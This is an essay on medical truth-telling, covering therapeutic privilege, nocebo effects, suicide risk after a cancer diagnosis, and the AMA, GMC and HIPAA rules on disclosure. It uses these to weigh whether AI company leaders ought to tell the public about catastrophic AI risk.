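A conversation with a doctor often ends the worry caused by a test result. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* mentions a woman who saw an abnormal result one weekend and thought she had cancer until she reached her doctor on the next working day. A phone call that weekend could have spared her this distress. A person frightened by an AI leader's warning can't call that leader for similar reassurance.

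### The weeks after a cancer diagnosis

The best evidence that distressing news can kill comes from *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* (2012), which used national records covering more than six million Swedes from 1991 to 2006. In the first week after diagnosis, cancer patients died by suicide at 12.6 times the rate of people without cancer, and over the first year at 3.1 times that rate. They died of heart and circulatory disease at 5.6 times the normal rate in the first week and 3.3 times over the first four weeks.

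In absolute terms, suicide was rare. The rate in that first week was 2.5 per 1,000 person-years, or about one patient in 21,000. There were 29 suicides, and two or three would have been expected anyway. Heart and circulatory disease killed 1,318 patients in the same week, or about one in 450, which was roughly 1,080 more than the normal rate would produce. If the news caused all the excess deaths, the danger Anna's surgeon has in mind is about forty times as common as suicide.

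Hearing the diagnosis almost certainly didn't cause all of the deaths in the week that followed. People are often very ill by the time a doctor finds their cancer. Cancer can cause blood clots, and some patients have major surgery within days. Others learn about a tumor only because they are in the hospital with a failing heart and a scan happens to show it. Many of these patients would have died that week even if nobody had told them they had cancer.

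The Swedish researchers partly dealt with this problem by comparing the period before each patient's death with an earlier period in the same person's life, and got much the same result. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as smoking or a weak heart, but not for anything that arrived with the cancer. To isolate the effect of the news, researchers would need patients with the same cancers who hadn't been told. Such patients were probably common in Chicago when Oken surveyed doctors there.

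The news of a diagnosis probably accounts for more of the suicides than the illness does. Patients can't kill themselves over a diagnosis they don't know about, and the risk of suicide was highest in the first week after diagnosis, although the illness often gets worse later. But pain and weakness also drive people to suicide, and some patients will have guessed their diagnosis before they were told.

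In American data, the word "cancer" does not seem to be enough by itself to raise the risk of suicide. *Suicide Risk Among Individuals Diagnosed With Cancer in the US, 2000-2016* reports a suicide rate about seven times that of the general population in the first six months after diagnosis, returning to about normal after five years. Over the whole period, the rate was 1.9 times the general rate for people whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, but slightly below the general rate for people with prostate or thyroid cancer, which are often very treatable. Those long averages could hide a brief rise just after diagnosis. Even so, patients seem to respond more to what the diagnosis means for them, or to how ill they are, than to the word "cancer", which the doctors of 1961 avoided.

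For pancreatic cancer, one of the deadliest cancers, *Suicide Risk and Associated Factors in Patients with Pancreatic Cancer* cites a suicide rate nearly ten times normal in the first two months after diagnosis, about seven times normal for the rest of the first year, and not clearly above normal after five years. Recovery from the bad news doesn't explain all of this decline, because the few patients still alive after five years tend to be those whose cancer was less dangerous to begin with.

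The circumstances in which people receive bad news also seem to affect how much it harms them. In *Suicide risk among individuals diagnosed with cancer*, a nationwide study of 4.7 million people, those diagnosed early in the pandemic had a suicide risk about 30% higher than those diagnosed before it. They may have received the same news with fewer visitors and less access to their doctors. Their cancers may also have been more advanced because they had put off seeing a doctor.

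A doctor who takes these figures seriously has better options than withholding the diagnosis. Most cancer patients will find out anyway, when they have surgery or get sicker. If the danger is greatest in the first week, the doctor can arrange to see the patient again within that time.

### Warnings that bring on what they describe

A warning sometimes seems to produce the symptom it mentions. In this nocebo effect, the opposite of the placebo effect, a person who expects harm feels it or notices it more. In a well-known study published in 2007, Mondaini and colleagues warned some men taking a drug that it might cause sexual side effects and didn't warn others. The warned men reported more of those effects.

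Some of the warned men may have developed sexual problems because the warning made them worry, since worrying about sex can interfere with it. Others may have had the problem anyway and mentioned it only because of the warning. The warning harmed the first group but may have helped the second, who could now ask for a different drug. The number of reports doesn't show how many men were in each group.

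*Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* describes research in which learning an APOE result worsened both people's ratings of their own memory and their scores on objective memory tests. The test scores are harder to dismiss as a difference in reporting. If expecting to forget makes people forget, then REVEAL's reassuring mood scores did not capture one kind of harm.

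The radiologists in *Meyer* relied on a similar idea when they did not mention fatal reactions. Surgeons worry about it too. *Development, piloting, and evaluation of an evidence-based informed consent form*, a plan for a study of knee replacements, notes that consent forms concentrate on risks because of the fear of liability, and that this may add to patients' anxiety and to the nocebo effect. It proposes rewriting the forms so that patients can understand how big the risks are, rather than leaving the risks out.

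The nocebo effect gives an AI leader little reason to stay silent. A man can develop a sexual problem because his doctor mentioned it, but expecting an AI catastrophe doesn't cause one. The effect may still apply in part to the fear itself, since some people may cope worse with the truth about AI if experts keep saying that ordinary people couldn't cope with it.

### A warning that usually turns out wrong

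Psychiatrists have a related worry about telling young people that they seem to be at risk of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. These patients may have mild hallucinations or strange suspicions but still recognize them as odd. Zhang, McConnell and colleagues (2022), in *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis*, report that about 26% of them develop psychosis within roughly three years, compared with 0.43% of the general population. About three in four patients given this frightening label will therefore not develop the illness in that time, but they may face stigma, take powerful drugs they don't need, or hear "at risk" as "ill".

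The same applies to a warning about AI. If Hubinger's figure of just over 10% is right, an AI catastrophe probably won't happen, and many people will have worried about something that never came. Like the three patients in four, they wouldn't have been misinformed, but the worry would still have been unpleasant.

Evidence from patients suggests that distressing information does less harm than feared. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which people felt less distressed and more in control of their health after hearing that they were at risk. In another study, every patient wanted some information at some point, and 57% wanted it as early as possible, although 15% preferred to hear only part of it at first. Zhang and colleagues favor full disclosure in the vast majority of cases, even though good evidence that early treatment works is still lacking.

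Part of the relief probably came from having an explanation. These patients had gone to a clinic because something frightening was happening in their heads, and they learned from the label what it might be. A warning about AI doesn't bring that relief to someone who has never worried about AI, but it doesn't stigmatize her either. An employer or a friend might hold a patient's psychosis risk against her because it is particular to her, while everyone shares the risk from AI.

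### What this implies for news about AI

A leader who wanted direct evidence of how warnings about AI affect people would need an experiment. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues doesn't provide that evidence, because they didn't ask how anxious or hopeful people felt afterwards or check whether anyone went on to sign a petition.

A useful trial would give some people a frank warning and others an unrelated news story, then measure their anxiety, sleep and hope the next day and months later, and record what they did in response. To rule out serious harm to more than one listener in 1,000, researchers would need to give the warning to about 3,000 people and find no cases. They would also struggle to find people who had never heard such a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of the public already said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

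For now, a leader deciding whether to tell the public about fears of an AI catastrophe has to extrapolate from studies of patients. Most listeners would probably be upset for a while and then carry on, as the ε4 carriers did. People who were already anxious or depressed would be at greatest risk, and the leader would have no counselor to prepare them and no way to check on them afterwards.

A leader speaks to so many people that he can't ignore a harm just because it is rare. If 250 million adults heard the news in the same week, and it raised suicides as much as a cancer diagnosis does in its first week, about 11,000 people would die. That estimate is surely far too high, because a cancer patient learns that she herself is ill, perhaps while in pain, and may expect to die within months, while the leader's listeners learn of a risk they share with everyone. But even at a hundredth of that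 rate, about 110 people would die, which ought to matter to a leader, as it would to a doctor.

Those deaths are an argument for silence only if silence would prevent them. In 2026 it mostly wouldn't, because Amodei, Hubinger and others had already given the warning, and another executive repeating it would add little fear. Silence might have prevented more deaths when hardly anyone had heard the idea. A leader can also reduce the harm while still telling people, for example by giving the odds as well as the worst case. The wisdom-tooth patients suggest that the format matters too, and an alarming video may be the worst choice.

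He might object that patients can act on their news and the public can't. APOE carriers, for instance, were more likely than non-carriers to plan to buy long-term care insurance, according to *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*. But even if a voter can do less than that about AI, telling her wouldn't necessarily do more harm. The carriers in REVEAL knew before they took the test that the result would have no medical use, and most coped well.

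## The ethical case against protective silence, and its defenders

A doctor might be wrong to keep the truth from a patient even with proof that it would hurt her badly. Until the late twentieth century, though, according to the encyclopedia entry *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of*, philosophers often treated a fatal diagnosis as a standard exception to the rule of truthfulness, because the expected distress seemed to outweigh the case for telling.

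Ethicists still disagree about therapeutic privilege. *Telling is Caring*, an article about dying children, cites some scholars who think it generally wrong for competent patients and others who would allow it in specific situations. The article adds that Beauchamp and Childress, whose medical ethics textbook is probably the best known, consider the privilege "uncontroversial" in an emergency, or when the patient is incompetent or has waived the right to be informed. But a doctor doesn't need the privilege in those situations, so this agreement doesn't settle Anna's case.

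### What a doctor would have to know

Opponents of the privilege often begin by writing out the argument for it. The philosopher Alan Goldman did this, and Rorty (2009), in *Professional Roles/Paternalism*, summarizes his version in notes for a philosophy course:

1. The truth may make a patient depressed or lead her to choose worse treatment.
2. It may therefore damage her health.
3. People who consult doctors care about health and long life.
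4. Worse health or an earlier death would therefore go against the patient's own values.

The conclusion is that a doctor may sometimes override a patient's right to the information. Goldman rejects the third premise, at least in the strong form the argument needs. People care about health, but they also fight wars and spend their money on other things. A woman might prefer three months of knowing she is dying to six months of not knowing, and her doctor can't rule that out just because she came to see him.

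Buchanan (1978), in *Medical Paternalism*, attacked a simpler argument: doctors must minimize harm, this news would do great harm, so the doctor may withhold it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because silence might do even more harm. Once the argument includes that comparison, Buchanan can turn it against the doctor:

1. A doctor may withhold the truth to prevent harm only if telling would be worse for the patient, on balance, than not telling.
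2. To know that, he has to compare how the rest of her life would go with the truth and without it.
3. Medical training doesn't equip anyone to make that comparison.

Doctors rarely know enough to justify withholding information from a patient. A doctor who expects the news of a slow cancer to make a man miserable would need to know how long the misery would last, whether the man would find out anyway, and whether he would retire early or make peace with his brother if he knew. The doctor would also need to know how much each of these mattered to the man, and a medical degree gives no special insight into that.

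Anna's surgeon could answer that he doesn't need to imagine her whole life to know that a heart attack in his office would be bad for her. He is right, and the case for the privilege seems strongest when the danger is physical and immediate. But he still has to weigh that danger against what Anna loses by not knowing, including the chance to refuse an operation that might give her a stroke.

A doctor who can't tell whether his patient's life would go better with the news or without it might also say that he can't know he ought to tell her. But he doesn't have to decide alone. He can ask her how much she wants to hear, and she knows more about her life than he does. If he tells her and the news does her more harm than good, he can at least see that and try to help, whereas if he wrongly keeps quiet, neither of them may ever find out.

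Buchanan also considered the idea that patients authorize this protection by going to a doctor. Few patients have agreed to this. A patient who has explicitly agreed has waived disclosure, and her doctor can rely on that waiver instead of therapeutic privilege.

Many doctors have believed they could judge how much truth each patient could bear. *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* (Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit, 2023) quotes a nineteenth-century physician who compared the truth to the medicine in a doctor's saddlebag and said the patient should get "only as much as is good for him". Lipkin takes a milder view in *On Telling Patients the Truth*, arguing that most patients should hear as much of the truth as they can understand, but that hearing more than they want may badly damage some of them.

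Doctors may not be good at telling which patients would rather not know. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, where most viewers preferred the doctor who admitted being unsure, viewers' preferences were not clearly linked to their education, whether they had had similar symptoms, or how badly they generally tolerated uncertainty. With only 111 viewers, the experiment could have missed a moderate link. But a doctor who judges by a patient's schooling or manner is probably guessing. Cox and colleagues warn that such guesses may also create inequalities, because doctors would tell some patients less than others for no good reason.

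A leader who keeps quiet about AI to spare people fear has to make Buchanan's comparison for millions of strangers. One would lose a year's sleep and gain nothing, while another would change careers and be glad of it. Health officials can use averages when they decide whether to offer a screening test, because they can count something, such as deaths prevented. The leader has no such count. Nobody has measured how much better or worse people's lives go when they know that AI might end them, and people would disagree about what counts as better. The leader can't easily ask them either, because the question would reveal most of what the leader is withholding.

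### Whose distress the silence relieves

Richard Cabot, a Boston physician, recalled in 1903 that he had been taught as a Harvard medical student that a doctor could lie if he was sure he was doing it for the patient's good and not his own profit. That rule works only if doctors know their own motives.

Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, argued in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984) that doctors find it painful to give bad news and to admit how little they know, and that silence spares them from doing either. A doctor can easily mistake his relief at staying silent for concern about his patient. If he does, his belief that she couldn't bear the truth is weak evidence that she couldn't.

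Some evidence supports this. Oken's survey of Chicago doctors suggested that feelings shaped their policy on what to tell cancer patients more than the experience they cited. *Rights, Truth and Consent*, a set of Queensborough Community College class notes on an essay by the philosopher Sissela Bok, lists the similar reply that doctors who conceal the truth more often base their estimates of harm on their own fears than on patients' observed behavior.

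Katz was especially concerned with uncertainty. Surgeons of his time disagreed about how much tissue to remove for breast cancer, but a patient might hear only her own surgeon's confident recommendation. Doctors may fear that patients will stop trusting them if they admit doubt. Cox and colleagues found no clear effect of such admissions on viewers' trust in the doctor or on how competent the doctor seemed, although they cite a study in children's medicine where trust and confidence fell. The fear is reasonable, but it concerns the doctor's standing and has little to do with injury to the patient.

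A doctor could reply that a mixed motive doesn't make him wrong, since he may dread telling a patient about her cancer and still be correct that the news will make her suicidal. Discomfort can also make people speak, and some blurt out bad news because they can't stand to keep it to themselves. Katz therefore gives doctors a reason to distrust their own prediction until somebody less involved has checked it, but he doesn't show that silence is wrong in any given case.

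AI leaders have at least as much reason to find the subject uncomfortable. If they say their technology might kill everyone, they can expect someone to ask why they are building it. They may also have to admit that they don't know how to prevent the disaster, as Hubinger did when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Staying silent lets them avoid both conversations, whether or not they believe the public could handle the warning.

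### What known concealment does to trust

In 1847, the American Medical Association made it a sacred duty to avoid discouraging patients. Two years later, a Connecticut doctor named Worthington Hooker published *Physician and patient*, which includes a chapter on truthfulness. In the book, he answers Thomas Percival, who had defended falsehood in some cases. Hooker argues that doctors are wrong to assume the truth would certainly do harm. Attempts to deceive usually fail, and a patient who discovers the deception is worse off than if she had heard everything at the start. She also loses confidence in her doctor, which Hooker thought especially harmful for children and the insane. He adds that once doctors allow some deception, they have no obvious place to stop.

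His broadest argument concerns people whom the doctor never meets:

1. If doctors deceive patients whenever they think it best, people will come to know this.
2. People who know it can't rely on a doctor's reassurance.
3. A false reassurance comforts a patient only if she relies on it.

If doctors routinely deceived patients for their own good, the deception would therefore stop helping them. Suppose that 100 people have the same kind of lump, and that ten of the lumps are cancer. If doctors call a lump harmless only when it is, 90 people hear the good news and all of them can believe it. If doctors also say it to half of the cancer patients, 95 people hear it and five of them have cancer, or one in 19. If they say it to everyone, one in ten of those who hear it has cancer, the same risk they faced before they saw the doctor. This policy also harms the 90 healthy people, because no doctor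 can reassure them.

Hooker thought that doctors could sometimes withhold the truth and needn't answer every question fully, as long as they said nothing false. But when patients know that doctors withhold things, silence does some of the same harm as lying. If patients learn that surgeons don't mention risks that might frighten them, a patient who hears of no risks will wonder what her surgeon left out. The harm is smaller because she can still ask him directly and believe the answer.

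Hooker's opponents can fairly reply that American doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients for more than a century after he wrote, under a code that anyone could read, and people kept going to them. Trust in doctors may be more durable than he supposed. But sick people had few alternatives, and nobody knows how many delayed seeing a doctor because they expected him to hide bad news.

An AI leader's fears would be harder to keep secret than a single patient's diagnosis. Hundreds of employees may know what the leader knows, and in the autumn of 2026 some of them resigned publicly or talked to reporters. Hiding the fears would also risk trust that the company may need later. People who had caught the company hiding them would have reason to doubt its assurance that a new model was safe, and might lose time doubting its warning to stop using an old one at once. They might also doubt more candid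 companies, just as Hooker expected one doctor's deception to make people distrust other doctors.

### Whether the policy could be announced

Sissela Bok (1999), in *Lying*, a book that she first published in 1978, discusses lies to the sick, other paternalistic lies and lies for the public good in separate chapters. A leader who deceived the public about AI to spare it fear would arguably belong in all three. Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, paraphrases her basic argument as follows:

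1. Everyone benefits enormously from living where people generally tell the truth, since otherwise nobody could learn anything from books or from other people.
2. A liar needs other people to keep telling the truth, or nobody would believe her lie.
3. She therefore takes the benefits of a practice without doing her part to maintain it.
4. She has no reason to think that she is a special case.

Bok concludes that there is a strong presumption against lying, but she allows exceptions. Her argument is about lies, which she defines as statements that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, but it extends to some silences. Fullinwider imagines a doctor who has seen bad preliminary test results but comes into the hospital room looking cheerful and says, truthfully, that the final results will arrive tomorrow. Anna's surgeon similarly relies on her assumption that surgeons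 mention serious risks, without which his silence wouldn't calm her.

Bok proposes a test of publicity to find the exceptions. Someone tempted to lie should first look for truthful alternatives and weigh the effects of the lie, including its effect on truthfulness in general. She should then consult friends, colleagues and people quite unlike her, and ask whether a reasonable public would accept her reasons. Bok includes outsiders because people who plan a lie find excuses too easily, while people who have been lied to almost never think the lie was justified.

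According to Queensborough Community College's notes, doctors usually offer three excuses for concealing the truth: patients wouldn't understand it, don't want it, or would be harmed by it. None of these justifies concealment as a general policy. Understanding depends partly on how the doctor explains things, most patients say they want to know, and the harm is often smaller than the doctor expects.

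But a defender of therapeutic privilege can also use Bok's test. Healthy people choosing a rule before any of them knew who would fall ill might well let a surgeon delay mentioning a frightening risk to a patient whose fear could cause a heart attack. They would have little reason to let surgeons leave out anything they thought would upset a patient. The test therefore rules out broad concealment but not the narrow exception that courts describe, which has been public for decades. The result also depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. If only people who already value truth above comfort count, that definition decides the result in advance.

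Suppose the leading AI companies announced that whenever they privately thought a danger was bad enough to cause widespread fear, they would tell the public it was under control. Hardly anyone would accept this policy, and announcing it would make every later reassurance worthless. People could accept other kinds of secrecy. For example, a company might announce that it won't publish the details if one of its models works out how to make a dangerous virus. This would hide the method but not the existence of the danger, and most people would probably agree that it protects them.

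### What members of the public accept

Bok's test depends on what the public would accept, and researchers have asked some members of the public. For *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, Pugh, Kahane and colleagues (2015) recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant was paid 50 cents to read about two patients and rate, from 1 to 7, several things the doctor could do. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as a judgment that the action was acceptable.

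One patient was an 85-year-old woman with terminal cancer and a few weeks to live. Her family had asked the doctor not to tell her because they believed she couldn't cope. The other was a man with motor neuron disease, which would paralyze him over one to a few years and then kill him unless he went on a breathing machine. His family wasn't involved. The table gives the share of participants who found each course of action acceptable. A dash means the survey didn't ask about that action for that patient.

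| What the doctor does | Terminal cancer | Motor neuron disease |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the full truth | 47.5% | 95.5% |
| Tells the basic truth and allows for questions | 70% | 50% |
| Tells the truth with a positive outlook | 47.5% | – |
| Says nothing unless the patient asks | 33.5% | – |
| Says nothing | – | 3% |
| Lies | 7% | – |
| Asks the family what to tell | – | 21.5% |

Almost nobody found it acceptable to lie to the woman, but fewer than half found it acceptable to tell her everything. Nearly everyone found it acceptable to tell the man. Pugh and colleagues suggest the difference arises because the man has a year or more to organize his affairs and decide how to live, so the information is more useful to him.

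That is plausible, but the cases differ in other ways. The woman is 85, and some people may think it kinder to spare a very old person the news. Her family has also asked the doctor not to tell her, which gives him some evidence that the news would hurt her and means that telling her would go against their wishes. People in the study didn't defer to families in general, since two-thirds thought it unacceptable to ask the man's family what to tell him, but asking a family for instructions is different from refusing a request it has already made. The survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to present the same patient with the same illness and vary only the family's request or the time left.

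Families' requests may not match what patients want. Tse, Chong and Fok (2004) note in *Breaking bad news* that many Chinese families object to telling a dying relative the truth and that doctors often comply, although most people in a Hong Kong population study said they would want the information.

Pugh and colleagues conclude that doctors should have more freedom to judge when some deception is justified, as long as they don't lie. The participants' answers give this limited support. The most popular option for the woman was telling her the basic truth, which would presumably still let her know she was dying. Participants could call several options acceptable without preferring any of them. Pugh and colleagues acknowledge that participants were judging the deception of somebody else, which is easier to approve of than being deceived oneself. The sample was small, and everyone answered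 the questions in the same order, so earlier questions may have affected later answers.

The participants distinguished lying from withholding more sharply in these cases than they did in general. When the survey asked about the general principle, about 42% said that giving someone false information was worse than misleading them with selected truths, and about as many said it was no worse.

If time explains the gap, a belief that AI may cause a catastrophe within a decade is more like the man's illness than the woman's, because people would have years to use the information.

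### A harsh truth that changes nothing

Some truths are harsh and can change nothing, and a doctor may have a good case for withholding them. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. The truth would cause real suffering.
2. No decision, plan or farewell depends on it.
3. Nothing suggests that the person would want to know it anyway.

It may sometimes be right for a doctor to say nothing. Suppose a man has an hour to live after a car crash and doesn't know that it killed his brother. If he doesn't ask about his brother, it is hard to see what the doctor would achieve by telling him.

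The second premise is true less often than doctors used to think. A patient with incurable cancer can still write a will, turn down a last round of chemotherapy or call her son. Some people also care about knowing the truth even if they can't act on it. That is why the third premise matters, and a doctor needs to know something about the patient to be confident of it.

Björk and Hirsch (2024), in *An "ethics of strangers"?*, argue that what a doctor may do in the name of a patient's autonomy depends on how well the doctor knows the patient's life, concerns and needs. A family doctor who has known a patient for thirty years might withhold something and plausibly say that she was respecting what the patient cared about. If a doctor who met a competent patient that morning makes the same claim, they call it "plain and bad paternalism, full stop". They are right that he can't claim to honor values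 he doesn't know. But the doctor at the crash could defend himself more simply by saying that he kept quiet out of kindness during the man's last hour, which required no theory about the man's deepest values.

An AI leader doesn't know nearly everyone he addresses, and he can argue that the truth would change nothing only if the public is powerless. If an asteroid were certain to hit the Earth next month, silence might be defensible, although many people would want to know so they could decide how to spend the month. Catastrophic AI risk depends on what companies and governments do, and voters can influence both. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, so telling the public could make people safer if they used the information to win such a delay.

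One person's share of that influence is tiny, but the stakes are large enough to make up for it. Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a campaign by a million people lowered its chance by a tenth of a percentage point. The campaign would save eight million lives on average, or eight for each campaigner. The real effect might be much smaller, and a clumsy campaign could make things worse. But a leader would need strong evidence that the effect was zero before calling the truth useless.

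He would also have to avoid a circular argument. The public can't affect a danger it hasn't heard about, so the truth may look useless because it has been withheld.

### Waiting until the patient is ready

A doctor may also want to postpone bad news until the patient is ready to hear it. Even strict critics of concealment usually accept some delay. A patient waking from anesthesia may be too confused to follow her surgeon, and if she has nothing to decide that day, he respects her judgment better by waiting until she can think clearly. The AMA also allows doctors to give information gradually.

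Rees, in *Patient Autonomy and Withholding Information*, makes a more ambitious argument for withholding, starting from the idea that respect for autonomy is the main reason to disclose anything:

1. Autonomy is the capacity to make rational choices that fit one's own values and goals.
2. A piece of information can lead someone to act against the goals that she endorses on reflection.
3. Some patients know this about themselves and tell their doctor so, explicitly and forcefully.

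Rees concludes that in rare cases a doctor can support a patient's autonomy by withholding information. For example, a man who badly wants to finish a painful course of rehabilitation might know that he quits whenever he hears poor odds. If he asks his therapist not to mention the odds, her silence helps him do what he has decided to do.

Rees doesn't excuse doctors who decide for the patient whether to disclose a risk. She once refused to consider a drug because a television commercial mentioned a permanent side effect, then discovered that the drug she was already taking carried the same risk. She argues that her doctor wronged her by not telling her, although she thinks her consent was still valid.

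Rees requires an explicit request, so her argument supports waiver more than therapeutic privilege. It still counters the common assumption that more information always makes a person freer.

A doctor may delay bad news because the patient has asked to wait or is still recovering from anesthesia, but these reasons give an AI leader little justification for delay. The public hasn't asked him to wait, and it isn't temporarily unable to understand the news. He could reasonably spend a few days checking a frightening test result before announcing it. But if he is waiting for people to become calm enough to hear that AI might kill them, he needs some idea of how they would become calmer while they know nothing about the danger.

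### The right not to know

Some patients would rather not know. Lipkin describes being about to tell a distinguished philosopher that he had cancer. The philosopher told him, "I want to know the truth", but then said that cancer was the one thing he couldn't take and wouldn't want to know about. He had watched his mother die slowly and painfully of it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the same article of a European convention on human rights and medicine recognizes both a right to medical information and a right not to know it. The two rights can conflict, because a patient who refuses information may lack what he needs to make an autonomous decision about treatment. They cite Andorno's proposal that the right not to know can apply once a person understands enough to make that decision autonomously. For people at risk of psychosis, they add the conditions that the patient should know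 there is some risk and that the doctor can say more if asked.

Both conditions are hard to meet in the case of Lipkin's philosopher. His doctor can hardly keep him ignorant while telling him that he is at some risk of cancer and offering further details. A doctor can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about his wishes before the test, when the question reveals nothing. Even then, the philosopher can't properly consent to chemotherapy without learning what it is for. Björk and Hirsch describe a doctor who gives a patient information she didn't want because the doctor knows it could change her decision about treatment. They think respect for autonomy might justify this if the doctor knows the patient well, but not if the two are strangers.

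The right not to know supports protective silence about AI less than it seems to. Each person holds the right individually, so one person's wish not to know can't decide what others may hear. People also can't exercise the right unless they know there is something to ask about. A leader who tells nobody treats the whole public as if it had refused the information, when most people never had the chance to accept or refuse it.

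Still, people who would rather not read about extinction have a legitimate complaint about alarming headlines, and a leader can do something about it. He can say once, plainly, that he thinks the danger is serious, and put his estimates and the grimmer scenarios where people who want them can find them. That would roughly meet the two conditions that Zhang and colleagues set for psychosis, though it would still upset some people who would have preferred to hear nothing.

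## What the rules now ask of doctors instead of silence

The American Medical Association no longer accepts therapeutic privilege. Britain's medical regulator accepts it only when the truth would seriously harm the patient, and American patients can usually read their own records even if a doctor thinks the contents will upset them. Doctors may still take their time giving bad news, as long as the patient gets the chance to hear it. An AI company leader could follow similar rules, and a California law already requires AI companies to follow some of them.

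### How the AMA replaced the privilege

Until 2006, the AMA's guidance on informed consent let doctors keep quiet about a risk if mentioning it posed "an immediate and serious psychological threat" to the patient. The association's ethics council recommended dropping this exception. The annual meeting adopted the new policy that June, according to O'Reilly (2006, *AMA*).

In its report to the AMA, the council argued that a patient who doesn't know the truth may miss treatment she needs or make plans she would have changed had she known. Like Hooker, it feared that concealment would make patients lose trust in the whole profession. The council also thought that detailed information could ease anxiety, but it admitted that little was known about how much alarming news harms patients, so it didn't rest its case on proof that the truth is harmless. It thought that concealment may not be kind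 if the patient would have wanted to know.

Under the American Medical Association's current rule, Opinion 2.1.3, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is "ethically unacceptable." The only exception is an emergency in which the patient can't make an informed decision, and the doctor should still tell her once the emergency is over. If Anna arrived unconscious and had surgery at once, she would hear about it when she recovered.

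If Anna were awake, her surgeon would ask her, before he had anything alarming to tell her, how much she wanted to know and whether she would like someone else to hear it for her. He should respect her answer as long as it seems to be her own wish and not her family's. If she wants to know but fear is giving her chest pain that day, he can spread the conversation over several visits. He can also ask her family, his colleagues or an ethics committee whether waiting is likely to help. Meanwhile he monitors her and follows a definite plan, so that the delay doesn't become permanent. The plan ends with an offer of the full truth, which she can still decline.

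If the surgeon delays telling Anna about the risk of stroke, he has to delay the operation too. Otherwise she agrees to it without knowing the risk, just as she would have under the privilege. The AMA's procedure works less well if she needs the artery operation before her heart recovers. The emergency exception doesn't apply because she can still decide, so the surgeon would have to tell her, perhaps with a cardiologist in the room. A court might excuse him for keeping quiet, since the AMA's opinion is a rule of professional ethics and the privilege still exists in law.

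The council also said that a doctor may not delay disclosure merely to stop a patient from refusing treatment or to give her hope. The rule against delaying to give hope reverses the "sacred duty" of 1847. The 2006 opinion allowed delay only if early disclosure was "clearly contraindicated", meaning medically inadvisable. A 2016 revision dropped that phrase and tied the pace of disclosure to the patient's preferences and her ability to take in the news. The revision gives doctors less room to act on their own idea of what would upset her, but it also removes the one explicit threshold for delay.

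Some doctors at the 2006 meeting worried about families who don't want a dying relative to know. O'Reilly reports that the council's chair, Priscilla Ray, answered that it is practically impossible to shield patients from such information and that American medicine treats patients' autonomy as paramount. The opinion still leaves room for other cultures. For example, the doctor of the 83-year-old woman whose sons wanted her cancer kept from her could ask her, before the test results came back, whether she would like her sons to handle the news. If she said yes, he could tell them instead of her.

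In *Defining diagnostic disclosure in the acute care setting*, a review of 37 publications about hospital patients, Pitcher, Massimo and colleagues (2026) found that patients prefer a doctor to lead up to a diagnosis gradually. But a doctor who does this can stop too soon. A patient told only that she has "kidney problems" may not realize that she has chronic kidney disease. Pitcher and colleagues count this as partial disclosure, and they treat therapeutic privilege as the opposite of disclosure.

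### What counts as serious harm in Britain

British doctors work under a slightly looser rule. The General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* allows a doctor to withhold information "in very exceptional circumstances" if sharing it would cause the patient serious harm. The chance that the patient might become upset, refuse treatment or choose an alternative is not enough to count as serious harm. A doctor considering this exception should get legal advice first.

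The last of those exclusions exactly matches McLellan's reason in *Montgomery*. The guidance is less clear about harm that is more serious than distress but less serious than a heart attack, such as two months of depression. The legal advice is presumably meant to help with such cases.

A doctor who only wants to delay telling a patient something must follow a stricter procedure than the AMA's. He should tell her that there is more to discuss and arrange to discuss it as soon as that is appropriate. He must also record what he hasn't told her, why, and when he can tell her. The
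 record preserves his reasons as they were at the time. Spence was defending a lawsuit, nine years after the operation, when he gave his reasons at trial for not mentioning the risk of paralysis. Telling the patient that there is more to discuss also lets her ask for it sooner.

### The right to read your own record

American federal law also governs when a doctor or hospital may refuse to show a patient her own record. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, gives patients a right to see their records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to rules against "information blocking", or interfering with access to electronic health records. Neither covers which risks a surgeon must bring up in conversation. But once the information is in Anna's record, her surgeon needs a much better reason to withhold it than the fear it would cause her.

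In an example from HHS, the federal health department, HIPAA allows a provider to withhold information from a suicidal patient if a licensed professional judges that seeing it is reasonably likely to lead her to take her own life. General concerns about psychological or emotional harm aren't enough.

The Cures Act rules use the same standard of harm and add several conditions. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets them out as they stood on August 11, 2026. To hold back part of a patient's own record for her protection, a provider must meet all of these:

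- The provider reasonably believes that doing so will substantially reduce a danger to the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else.
- A licensed professional who treats or has treated the patient has judged the risk for her individually.
- The provider holds back no more than is necessary.
- The decision follows a written policy based on relevant expertise or, if no policy applies, rests on the facts of the case.
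- The provider respects any right the patient has to get the decision reviewed.

Providers may also withhold records that are wrong or may belong to somebody else. Under another exception, a provider may withhold a patient's information at her request, if nobody improperly encouraged her to ask.

Anna's surgeon might satisfy the first condition, because a heart attack is a physical danger. The doctor in *Pittman* would have had more trouble meeting it. His patient's depression could have justified a refusal only if the doctor had examined him and judged that the news was likely to endanger his life.

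The standard for refusing is lower when somebody else asks for the record. According to a table in ONC's *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize*, guidance from the federal office for health information technology, a provider may refuse a parent or other representative if access would cause substantial harm to the patient or another person, which can include emotional or psychological harm. Distress counts for a child whose mother asks but not for an adult who asks for herself, because the adult chooses to risk being upset and the child has no say.

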